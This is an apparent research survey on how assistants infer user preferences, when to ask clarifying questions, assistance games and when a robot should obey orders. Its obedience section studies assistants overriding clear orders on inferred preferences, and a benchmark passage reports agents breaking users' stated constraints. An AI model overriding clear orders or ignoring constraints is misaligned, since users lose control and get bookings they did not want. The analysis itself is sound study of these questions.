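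With 40 simulated users, the best setting raised Qwen3-8B's rating on new topics by 241 Elo points, which means it would win about 80% of comparisons with the original model. One language model simulated the users and another judged the answers. Real users may be less consistent, and some want different things in different areas. Jin and colleagues found people who liked step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick conclusions in everyday advice, and a single average of their preferences would blend the two.

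## Asking the user for what is missing

When an assistant can't tell which of a user's tastes applies today, it can ask. But answering takes the user's time, and some answers wouldn't change what the assistant does, so it needs to estimate how useful an answer would be before asking.

### The value of a question

The usual measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer will reduce uncertainty about the preference weights θ. Two formulas give the same number:

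H[θ] − E(H[θ | answer]) = H[answer] − E(H[answer | θ])

H is entropy in bits, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possibilities. Active inverse reward design chooses its questions with the right-hand formula, which is easier to compute because a yes/no question has only two answers. If every possible user would give a definite answer, the last term is 0, and the gain reaches its maximum of 1 bit when yes and no are equally likely.

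In the four-candidate example, the request for "the JetBlue flight" left a 43% chance that the user cares only about JetBlue, 37% that they also like cheap flights a little, 18% that they like expensive flights and 2% that they care only about cheapness. The assistant considers asking "Do you care which airline you fly with?" The first two types would say yes, so yes has a probability of 0.80 and the gain is

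0.80 × log₂(1/0.80) + 0.20 × log₂(1/0.20) = 0.72 bits

The question "Do you prefer cheaper flights?" has a smaller information gain. A user who cares only about JetBlue has no preference on price and, in this example, answers at random. The entropy of the answer is 0.97 bits, but 0.43 bits of that come from the random answers, which leaves a gain of 0.54 bits.

Now suppose the screen shows flights D and E from the user's second request. D is cheaper, and neither is JetBlue. The table compares the information in each answer with how much that answer improves this booking.

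| Question | Information gain | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Does price matter to you?" | 0.99 bits | 0 |
| "Do you care which airline you fly with?" | 0.72 bits | 0.17 |
| "Do you prefer cheaper flights?" | 0.54 bits | 0.18 |

The most informative question has no value here because the assistant would book D whatever the answer. A "yes" doesn't show whether the user wants to pay less or more, and after a "no" either flight will do. The question about airlines helps with a choice that involves no JetBlue flights because users who don't care about airlines probably like expensive flights.

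*Value of Information* (2026) therefore defines a question's net value as the expected improvement in the decision minus a fixed penalty c for asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value until no question has a positive net value, then acts. It should ask whether the user prefers cheaper flights if c = 0.1, but book D without asking if c = 0.2. The scale of θ never affects a booking for one person, but it does affect whether to ask, because doubling all the weights doubles the expected improvement from every question and leaves c unchanged. Future trips can also add to a question's value, since an answer about price could improve many later bookings even if it doesn't change this one.

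A fixed penalty for asking leaves out some features of real interruptions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older experiments in which the effect of an interruption on people's work depended on its timing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person, so that searching for a missing fact on one task leaves the person free to help with another. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking can also be less efficient than acting if the user can easily correct a mistake. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt their questions to these trade-offs and asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

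### Finding the features that a demonstration left unsettled

These calculations assume that the system's uncertainty is accurate, but careless teaching can make a system confident and wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who, while showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee, concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the laptop doesn't matter.

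Their model gives each feature i its own reliability βᵢ, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations. A person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) and a person who forgot about it (βᵢ = 0) therefore behave identically, and the robot has to ask which it is.

To decide what to ask about, the robot first uses a language model to remove features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. It then measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations by teachers who did or did not attend to that feature. The same test could work for travel. If a user's last ten bookings all cost under $200 but have arrival times spread across the day, the assistant should ask about arrival times.

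The robot then names the feature it is unsure about ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to that feature and a low β to the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm. They gave new demonstrations without guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or after an explanation that named the unsettled feature. The changes in normalised reward were small: it rose by 0.021 on average with the explanation and fell by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. The explanation helped mainly by telling the robot how to interpret the demonstrations. Without the separate β values, the reward fell by 0.017 even with an explanation. With separate β values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer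 significant.

Participants were also told in advance to care about all four features of the task, so the study did not test whether the method can tell if a user forgot a feature or did not care about it.

### Comparisons aimed at the gap

A person who struggled to demonstrate something may struggle again. In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot show two paths and ask which is better. Before it chooses the paths, it edits its beliefs about the weights, which it represents as a normal distribution:

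- For features that the demonstrations settled, it keeps the estimates.
- For unsettled features, it discards the estimates and makes the distribution flat, so that every weight is equally plausible.
- For features that are probably irrelevant, it concentrates the distribution near zero.

The robot then picks the pair of paths with the highest expected information gain. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the unsettled features, so the two paths tend to differ in those. A standard method would start from the uncorrected beliefs and use its first comparisons to correct errors.

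The robot can also tell the person to focus on the feature it is still unsure about. It then interprets the person's choice as if only that feature had affected it.

The researchers simulated two scenes, one with a stove and one with a coffee cup, and left one or two features unsettled in each. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the edited beliefs led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. The headline figure of 30.8% was the largest gain, and it came after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the initial demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

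In simulations with one unsettled feature, explanations helped at first, but the reward then declined as comparisons accumulated. A person who attends only to the laptop doesn't reveal how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. The researchers suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

In a study, 12 people each answered ten comparisons per task in the coffee scene. The edited beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations made the comparisons easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but participants did not significantly prefer having them, and one wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. The robot in this study received the correct list of unsettled features. In simulation, it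 sometimes flagged a feature that the demonstrations had settled and then discarded good evidence about it.

### How often language-model agents ask

Language-model agents could ask in ordinary words about what is missing, but they often don't. AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues' set of 48 computer tasks with ambiguous or missing parts, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools). Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task.

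| What was unclear | Success, ambiguous | Estimate with answers | Success, missing | Estimate with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 34.4% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With complete information, success was 76.5%. The estimates are far lower because they count an improvement only in runs where the agent asked. When the user's constraints were missing, every agent that finished the job broke one of them. The small estimated gain implies that agents asked in only about one in 20 of these runs, compared with roughly a third when the goal was missing. Agents seem to ask when they can't proceed, but not when proceeding might mean doing something the user would forbid.

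How often agents asked the user for missing information depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. The two GPT models had the most success with complete instructions but the least, on average, with incomplete ones.

The estimates assume that an answer supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then performs as well as if it had known from the start. Other evidence suggests this is optimistic. In the logic puzzles that Huang and colleagues used to test information seeking, models often stopped asking before they had enough facts, and telling them how many were missing helped only modestly. Models also differ in how well they use the replies. Given the same finished list of questions and answers from a game of 20 questions, stronger models identified the answer more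 often than weaker ones.

### Goals the user never mentioned

Users sometimes leave things out because they are wrong about what the system will do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting a credit-card payment at the end of the month. The chatbot immediately pays from the customer's current account and triggers overdraft fees.

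They built 500 planning problems of this kind in five settings. In each problem, a person wants two to six facts to be true at the end, such as one block being on top of another, but the robot knows only some of them. A language model is given the robot's incomplete goal, the real starting situation, the starting situation the person mistakenly believes is real, and the plan the person expects. The model must list everything the person wants and nothing else.

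None of the models asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence that they were reluctant to ask, because the prompt asked them directly for the list. In a second test, the researchers told the models to ask questions first, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that knew the true goals answered the questions. The table shows how often two models' lists were exactly right with the same final prompt.

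| Setting | Gemma 4 26B, no questions | Gemma 4 26B, after questions | Qwen3.5 27B, no questions | Qwen3.5 27B, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a lot in one setting but made Qwen worse in four of the five settings. After receiving answers, both models more often added goals that the person didn't have. The share of Qwen's lists with such additions rose from 11% to 36%. Some answers were false, such as the claim that the robot's incomplete list was complete. Others stated the whole goal, which made the task too easy. Both models are fairly small, and up to 39% of the runs in a setting did not finish, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

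### Training a model to ask

One remedy is to reward questions for the information they bring in. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to watch another agent's work and decide after each tool call whether to ask the user something. The reward for question Q with answer A is

R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

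where x is the conversation so far, G is a written statement of the user's true goal and L is its length in tokens. If the exchange raises the average probability of each token of the goal from 0.4 to 0.5, the reward is 0.22. Not asking earns 0, and a distracting question can earn less than that. In training, the simulated user revealed information only in reply to a specific, relevant question. Otherwise the model could have earned rewards with "Can you tell me more?"

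On simulated customer-service tasks, the trained model raised the average success of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions and slightly lowered success. Most of the gain came from the 50 airline tasks, with fewer than three extra successes per agent. The weakest agents also had little to gain. Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.4% of the time with vague instructions and 18% with full ones, so missing information was not its main problem. As the maximum number of questions increased, success peaked at intermediate limits and then levelled off or fell.

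### Looking before asking

Some missing facts are already in the user's email or shopping cart. The ACCORD method (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looks for them there without asking the user. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy everything on a shopping list in their email, but the cart still contains three unrelated products from an earlier visit. An agent that places the order without checking the cart will buy those too.

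ACCORD stops the agent before every action that changes something, such as placing an order or deleting a file. A second agent rereads the history for relevant facts and looks up missing ones without changing anything. It then approves the action or sends it back with the evidence against it.

On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 73.4% to 84.2%. Having GPT-5-mini criticise its own proposed actions, without looking anything up, lowered its success rate to 40.1%. Prompts that told the main agent to explore first and inspect real content instead of guessing raised GPT-5-mini's success rate to 60.4% on their own, so most of its gain didn't need ACCORD's second agent.

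ACCORD suits missing context better than missing preferences. It could find a company's fare limit in an email before booking "the JetBlue flight", but not a preference the user has never written down. It also uses more tokens per task, though it requires less of the user's attention.

### Copying a Bayesian questioner

To learn unwritten preferences, a model has to choose good questions and draw the right conclusions from the answers. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a program that does both by formula. In one task, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight film attributes. The program asks ten times which of two films the user prefers, each time choosing the pair with the highest expected information gain, and then recommends one of 40 other films.

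| Recommender | Picked the user's best film |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 3.2% |
| Trained on the program's questions and recommendations | 8.5% |
| Also trained to write down the program's beliefs | 34.5% |
| The Bayesian program | 41.0% |

A random pick would be right 2.5% of the time. The model that copied only questions and recommendations had gathered much of the necessary information, because the researchers recovered much of the program's success by applying the best possible inference to its conversations. The choice of questions also mattered, since a model that learned from a program with the same kind of beliefs but random questions reached only 17.6%.

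The skill did not transfer to new tasks, as models trained on two of the study's three tasks did no better on the third than the untrained model. Qiu and colleagues' training on flight choices did transfer to hotels and shopping, but their model only had to interpret choices, and their tasks were more similar to each other.

### When the user can't answer

All the methods that rely on answers have been tested mostly with people or programs that knew what they wanted.

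| Method | Assumption about the answers |
|---|---|
| Targeted comparisons (Merker and colleagues) | The person can tell which path is better and, after an explanation, considers only the named feature |
| Trained clarifier (Deng and colleagues) | The user knows the goal and reveals the relevant part when asked a specific question |
| Copied Bayesian questioner (Li and colleagues) | The user has fixed weights and always answers the same comparison in the same way |
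| ACCORD (Jiang and colleagues) | None, because it asks nothing |

Real users may not know the answer to a question about their preferences. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, a person's written description of their taste for risk was about as informative as two of their past choices. Such a person could probably choose between two flights more reliably than they could say how much they would pay to avoid a layover. Comparisons are therefore safer than requests for a description, although each comparison reveals less.

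Even occasional mistakes make answers much less informative. If one user in ten misunderstands the question about airlines and answers wrongly, its information gain falls from 0.72 to 0.36 bits. An assistant that ignores this possibility will ask too many questions and trust the answers too much. The bank customer's case is harder, because "Should I pay the rent now?" could get a sincere "yes" from someone who still expects the money to come from a credit card. Asking "Should I pay it from your current account?" would expose the misunderstanding.

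"I don't mind" can be a useful answer. If the assistant accepts it as a third reply to "Do you prefer cheaper flights?", the user who cares only about JetBlue no longer has to answer at random, and the information gain rises from 0.54 to 1.50 bits. The Bayesian program of Li and colleagues treats "no preference" as uninformative, so it discards the fact that the user values both films equally. But an assistant should be careful with "I don't know", which may mean that the user is indifferent or needs more information to choose.

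The user may also not reply at all, and an agent that waits indefinitely for an answer leaves the job unfinished.

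## Acting on an uncertain goal and deciding when to obey

An assistant that decides not to ask, or gets no reply, has to act while several goals are still possible. It also needs a policy for orders that conflict with what it has learned about the user.

### One red key among several

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* gives the example of a person and a robot in a grid world with four coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key opens only doors of its own colour. The person asks the robot, "Can you pass me the red key?", but several keys are red. If the person is heading for the yellow gem and only one red key is useful for reaching it, the robot can work out which one they mean.

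CLIPS, the system in the paper, assumes that the person has made a plan for both themselves and the robot, carries out their own part, and may say some of the robot's part aloud. As in the gem model of Ying and colleagues, a planner works out a joint plan for each gem, and the system infers the goal from how well each plan explains the person's words and moves. The robot then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across all the gems that are still possible.

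The best action on average may not be the best one for the likeliest goal. In one test problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. Suppose the other is a shortcut to the blue gem only, and the costs in steps are as follows:

| Robot unlocks | Cost if the goal is blue (60%) | Cost if the goal is green (40%) | Average cost |
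|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut | 8 | 30 | 16.8 |
| The door to both gems | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |

The robot should open the door to both gems, although the shortcut is better for the gem the person probably wants.

CLIPS can also do more than the person asked. In another problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and the robot fetches both.

#### Why the robot's own actions are not evidence

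The robot should learn about the person's goal only from the person's actions, even though the joint plan also predicts its own. Suppose the plan has the robot stand still at each step with probability 0.1 if the person's goal requires help and 0.9 if it doesn't, and the robot has stood still for three steps because it was unsure what to do. If it counted its own inaction as evidence, it would conclude by 729 to 1 that the person needs no help, and would keep standing still.

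The robot's own actions contain no information about what the person wants, because the robot chose them itself. CLIPS therefore counts only the person's actions. An outside observer watching two people cooperate can properly use both people's actions. If a booking assistant books JetBlue by default, it would be a mistake for it to later treat those bookings as a sign that the user is loyal to the airline.

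#### Results against literal instruction following

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 grid-world problems. They also showed these problems to 100 people, who judged what the person in each one wanted and how the robot should help. In the table, precision is the share of a method's chosen actions that were among the best ones.

| Method | Probability given to the true gem | Precision | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
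|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal instruction following | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |

GPT-4V is a vision model from 2023, and it received only the last frame of the animation that people watched, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The comparison with literal instruction following will stay relevant longer, because even a better language model can't work out which key "the red key" means if it ignores what the person is doing. In a simulated home, literal instruction following had a precision of 0.64, against 0.87 for CLIPS. However, the researchers wrote the problems themselves, and the simulated person followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes, while real people may plan only their own part.

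CLIPS considers every possible goal in turn, which works for four gems but not for millions of goals. It also chooses each action as if all uncertainty will disappear afterwards, so it never acts to gain information and can't ask clarifying questions.

### Games in which only one player knows the goal

CLIPS is an approximate solution to an assistance game. In an assistance game, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the preference weights θ that determine it. The score of a human policy πʰ and an assistant policy πʳ is

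J(πʰ, πʳ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜʰ, aₜʳ; θ)]

where aₜʰ and aₜʳ are the two players' actions and the discount factor γ, at most 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The assistant's best policy depends on how the human behaves. Most methods therefore fix a model of the human, which turns the game into a planning problem for one agent with θ hidden.

The reward in this game depends on the human's goal, θ, so an assistant gains nothing by making a bad booking look good, as it would if it were trained on users' ratings. But calculating the reward during training requires knowing θ, so this protection is available only where designers can supply the goals.

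#### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help a human build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the human sees the blueprint. Each correct change to a block scores +1 and each wrong one scores −1. The goal can be any of over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

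PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so it first learns that building loses points. It also shares the rewards from the human's actions, which it can hardly influence, and these rewards make the effect of its own actions harder to detect. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and a search algorithm adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. With the same simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, while the best version of PPO built 7%. The AssistanceZero assistant also reduced the number of blocks the human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

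The simulated human used to train the assistant has to resemble real people, who finished 80% of a house in ten minutes. A simulated human that planned for the highest reward finished 99%. One that imitated recordings of five people finished only 41%, because its small errors accumulated. One that combined imitation and planning finished 75% and predicted people's actions almost as well as pure imitation, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prepare for mismatches between simulated and real users in their conversational assistance game by giving the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it interacts with.

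Human players rated the final assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer building actions than when they worked alone. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the other extra blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way but have not tried it. This would be harder because most requests to a language model have no equivalent of a blueprint, which specifies exactly which blocks are right.

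#### What a learning assistant can guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who play T rounds together. The human's preference may change from round to round. In each round, the human takes an action, the assistant sees it and responds, and the assistant then learns the reward they both received. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight.

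Efficient algorithms can earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark's total reward over T rounds, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Halving the shortfall per round therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree in advance that certain sequences of human actions signal a change of the assistant's policy, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, and halving the shortfall per round takes about four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

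The result covers the hardest possible games, and an ordinary booking task may be much easier. The demands on the user are a bigger obstacle. The human has to calculate good policies for both players and then follow their own, much like the person in CLIPS, and few travellers would do that. The assistant also has to learn the reward after every round, so the traveller would have to rate every booking.

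#### When one round is enough

A robot that infers goals can leave its user with no way to get what they want. Lazarski and Fisac (2026) show this with building blocks in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. Two blocks already form a stack. The person wants either shape A, which needs two more blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, and the robot places the last.

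Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.2 and assumes that the person acts as if working alone. Someone who wants A must start at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to start at the side or on top. A block at the side therefore raises the probability of A to

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still considers B more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top, the robot infers B with certainty and completes it with a block at the side. So nothing the person does will produce A, and this is true whenever the initial probability of A is below 1/3, however rational the robot assumes the person to be.

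A pragmatic robot assumes that the person considers how it will react. Someone who wants B would start on top, since that leaves the robot in no doubt, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means A. The person can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning leads to the best possible play if every goal has its own signals and sending them doesn't reduce the reward. The block game qualifies because someone who wants B loses nothing by starting on top. If one action is the best signal for several goals, that action resolves only part of the uncertainty, and Lazarski and Fisac do not solve that case. The proof also assumes that people are almost perfectly rational.

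### Obeying an order or acting on inferred preferences

An order such as "book the 9:40 to Boston" is clearer than a block, but an assistant that has learned the user's preferences could still decide to book something else. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, work out when this would benefit the user. In each round of their model, a human orders one action and the robot either does it or does something else. The human knows the preference weights but makes mistakes according to the noisy-choice rule. The robot learns about the weights from the orders. Its autonomy advantage is

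Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

An assistant that always obeys has an advantage of 0. The traveller who is loyal to JetBlue values flights A, B and C at 0.6, −0.1 and −0.25. With β = 1, this traveller orders flight A only 52% of the time, and an obedient assistant gets an average reward of 0.23. An assistant that knows the weights always books A and gets 0.6, so its advantage over the obedient assistant is 0.37. With β = 5, the traveller rarely orders the wrong flight, and the advantage falls to 0.03.

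Milli and colleagues prove four main results about a robot whose list of features is correct:

- A robot that has the right value of β and acts on the average of its posterior never does worse than an obedient robot in expectation. It always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational.
- If a robot's estimate converges to the true weights, it eventually gains the full advantage and obeys an order only when the order is the best option.
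- A maximum-likelihood robot acts on the weights that make the orders most probable, and uses no prior. It follows the first order if any weights could make that order the best option. No other robot that acts on estimated weights is more obedient to the first order.
- A wrong value of β doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood robot does, because it only rescales the estimated weights. It can change what the posterior-average robot does, because β determines how strongly the orders count against the prior.

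Less rational humans can eventually gain more from such a robot, but they gain it more slowly because their orders are worse evidence about their preferences.

#### When the robot's model omits a feature

Suppose an assistant tracks only the airline and the price. Three flights are available, none of them on JetBlue, with prices of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The user orders the middle one because it is the only flight that arrives before a wedding. No weight on price makes that flight the best, since a user who likes low prices would prefer the first and a user who likes high prices would prefer the third. An assistant that acts on inferred weights will therefore never choose the middle flight, however often the user repeats the order.

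Simulations with ten true features show the same pattern. Robots that were missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some earned less than they would have by always obeying. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first but eventually gained the full advantage over always obeying. A long list of features is therefore safer than a short one. This is in tension with Masked IRL, which discourages a robot from using features that seem irrelevant, though it doesn't delete them.

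#### The case for each

Acting on inferred preferences is easiest to justify when the order was given by mistake. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. Some inference is also unavoidable. For example, a robot can't obey "pass me the red key" without deciding which key the person means. This question doesn't arise in the obedience model, where each order specifies exactly one action.

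The case for obedience is that the proofs in favour of autonomy assume a correct model, and a real assistant's model will be wrong somewhere. Mistakes made by obeying are also easier for the user to correct than mistakes made by overriding an order. If the user types the wrong date and the assistant books it, the user can see what went wrong and give a better order next time. But if the assistant refuses to book a flight the user needs to reach a wedding on time, a better order won't help, because the original order was already right.

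Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now. Their results support this for clear orders from the person the assistant works for. When an order leaves something open, as with the red key, inference helps the assistant obey. Fetching a second key that the person will need falls between these two cases because it goes beyond the order without contradicting it. A booking assistant that suspects the person gave the wrong date can ask before it buys the ticket, an option the obedience model leaves out.

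### Wrong models of how people behave

An assistant can misread a user if it models their behaviour wrongly, even when its list of features is complete. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares people who just pursue their goal with people who act to teach the robot their goal. A literal robot assumes the person is just pursuing the goal, while a pragmatic robot assumes the person is teaching.

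A literal robot with a teaching human provably never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a literal human. Let U(H, R) be the reward that human H and robot R earn together, with L for literal, T for teaching and P for pragmatic. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching human, so U(T, P) ≥ U(T, L). A teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, so U(T, L) ≥ U(L, L). The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P). The last two inequalities together give the result, U(T, L) ≥ U(L, P).

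Suppose that in the block game, one person in five wants shape A and the robot knows this. The table shows how often each pair builds the wrong shape.

| | Person teaches | Person acts literally |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic robot | 0% | 40% |

The literal robot always builds B. The pragmatic robot fails with literal people because half of those who want B start at the side, and the robot takes this to mean they want A. In this example, the pragmatic robot makes fewer mistakes overall if more than half of people teach, so the proof alone isn't enough to decide which robot to build. Lazarski and Fisac also argue that the pragmatic robot leaves people in control even if its model of them is wrong. Once someone learns how the robot interprets a block at the side, they can get either shape, whereas no one can get A from the literal robot.

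Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or dangerous. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others were told that a learner would watch them and also earned the learner's points. The pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one, even with the people who were trying to teach. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. This variation between people explains only part of the result, because in simulations it lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot.

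In the mushroom experiment by Sumers and colleagues, by contrast, listeners that reasoned about the speaker did better than literal ones. Those speakers chose from a menu of clear sentences, so their intentions were probably easier to model than those of the people in the grid experiment, who had to teach through their movements. An assistant's designers would have to test both assumptions on their own users.

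#### Better predictions, worse inferences

A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately can lead to worse inferences about their goals. In an example using the numbers from Milli and Dragan's proof, a JetBlue loyalist says "JetBlue" twice and "the usual" once, while a bargain hunter says "the usual" twice and "the cheap one" four times. Both models below give the loyalist a probability of 2/3 for "JetBlue" and 1/3 for "the usual", and differ only on the bargain hunter.

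| | "The usual" | "The cheap one" |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, bargain hunter | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, bargain hunter | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 is correct about the bargain hunter, and it makes the nine remarks four times as probable as Model 2 does. But it doesn't help identify who said "the usual", because it gives both users the same probability of saying it. Model 2 favours the bargain hunter by 2 to 1, and the bargain hunter did say it two of the three times. Model 1's advantage comes from predicting "the cheap one" more accurately, but that remark identifies the bargain hunter under either model. An assistant's designers should therefore test whether a model recovers known preferences, as well as how well it predicts what people say.

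#### What people compare

Comparisons raise the same problem. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip of behaviour with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

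Their alternative is that people prefer the clip with less regret:

regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that anyone could still earn from a given situation. The speeding car has high regret because its final situation is so bad. (When outcomes depend on chance, a fuller version of the formula judges the decision and ignores the luck.)

Fifty people who had learned the rewards in a game about a delivery van made 1,812 comparisons. The regret model predicted these better, with an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. It also needed fewer comparisons to produce good driving. But with about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to nearly optimal routes, so using the wrong model here mainly meant needing more data.

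Other errors remain no matter how much data there is. If the reward is −1 for every step, the van should hurry to its destination, but if it is +1, the van should never arrive. Under the total-reward model, comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish these two cases, because adding 2 to every step's reward raises both clips' totals by the same amount.

### Errors that give no warning

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) defines a model of behaviour as robust to an error if learning from people who deviate from the model in that way still produces a reward close to the true one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the assumption that people always choose the best option isn't robust to any error, while the noisy-choice rule is robust to a fairly wide range of errors.

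*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that standard models, including noisy choice, are not robust to wrong assumptions about how much people discount the future or how likely each outcome is. An assistant that misjudges the risk of a missed connection can therefore learn the wrong preferences from a traveller who judged it correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality does more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may walk towards a small reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further off. A robot that assumes noisy choice will conclude that they don't want the larger one.

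In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) construct tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of human behaviour, so better models of people should usually help.

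A mistake about which options the user had can be worse than learning nothing. In the worst cases, according to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the robot learns the opposite of the true reward. Suppose the JetBlue loyalist books flight C, their least favourite, because it has the only free seat. If the assistant believes all three flights were available and uses β = 5, the booking favours a user with exactly opposite tastes by about 49 to 1.

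An assistant can detect some errors by checking whether any preferences explain what the user did. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) has the robot estimate a separate β for each human input and learn less from inputs with a low β. The order for the middle-priced flight would get a low β, since no weight on price makes that choice more likely than the 1/3 chance of a random pick. The assistant would therefore learn little from the order, but Milli and colleagues' results suggest that it should still carry it out, because an order that no preferences can explain is a sign of a missing feature.

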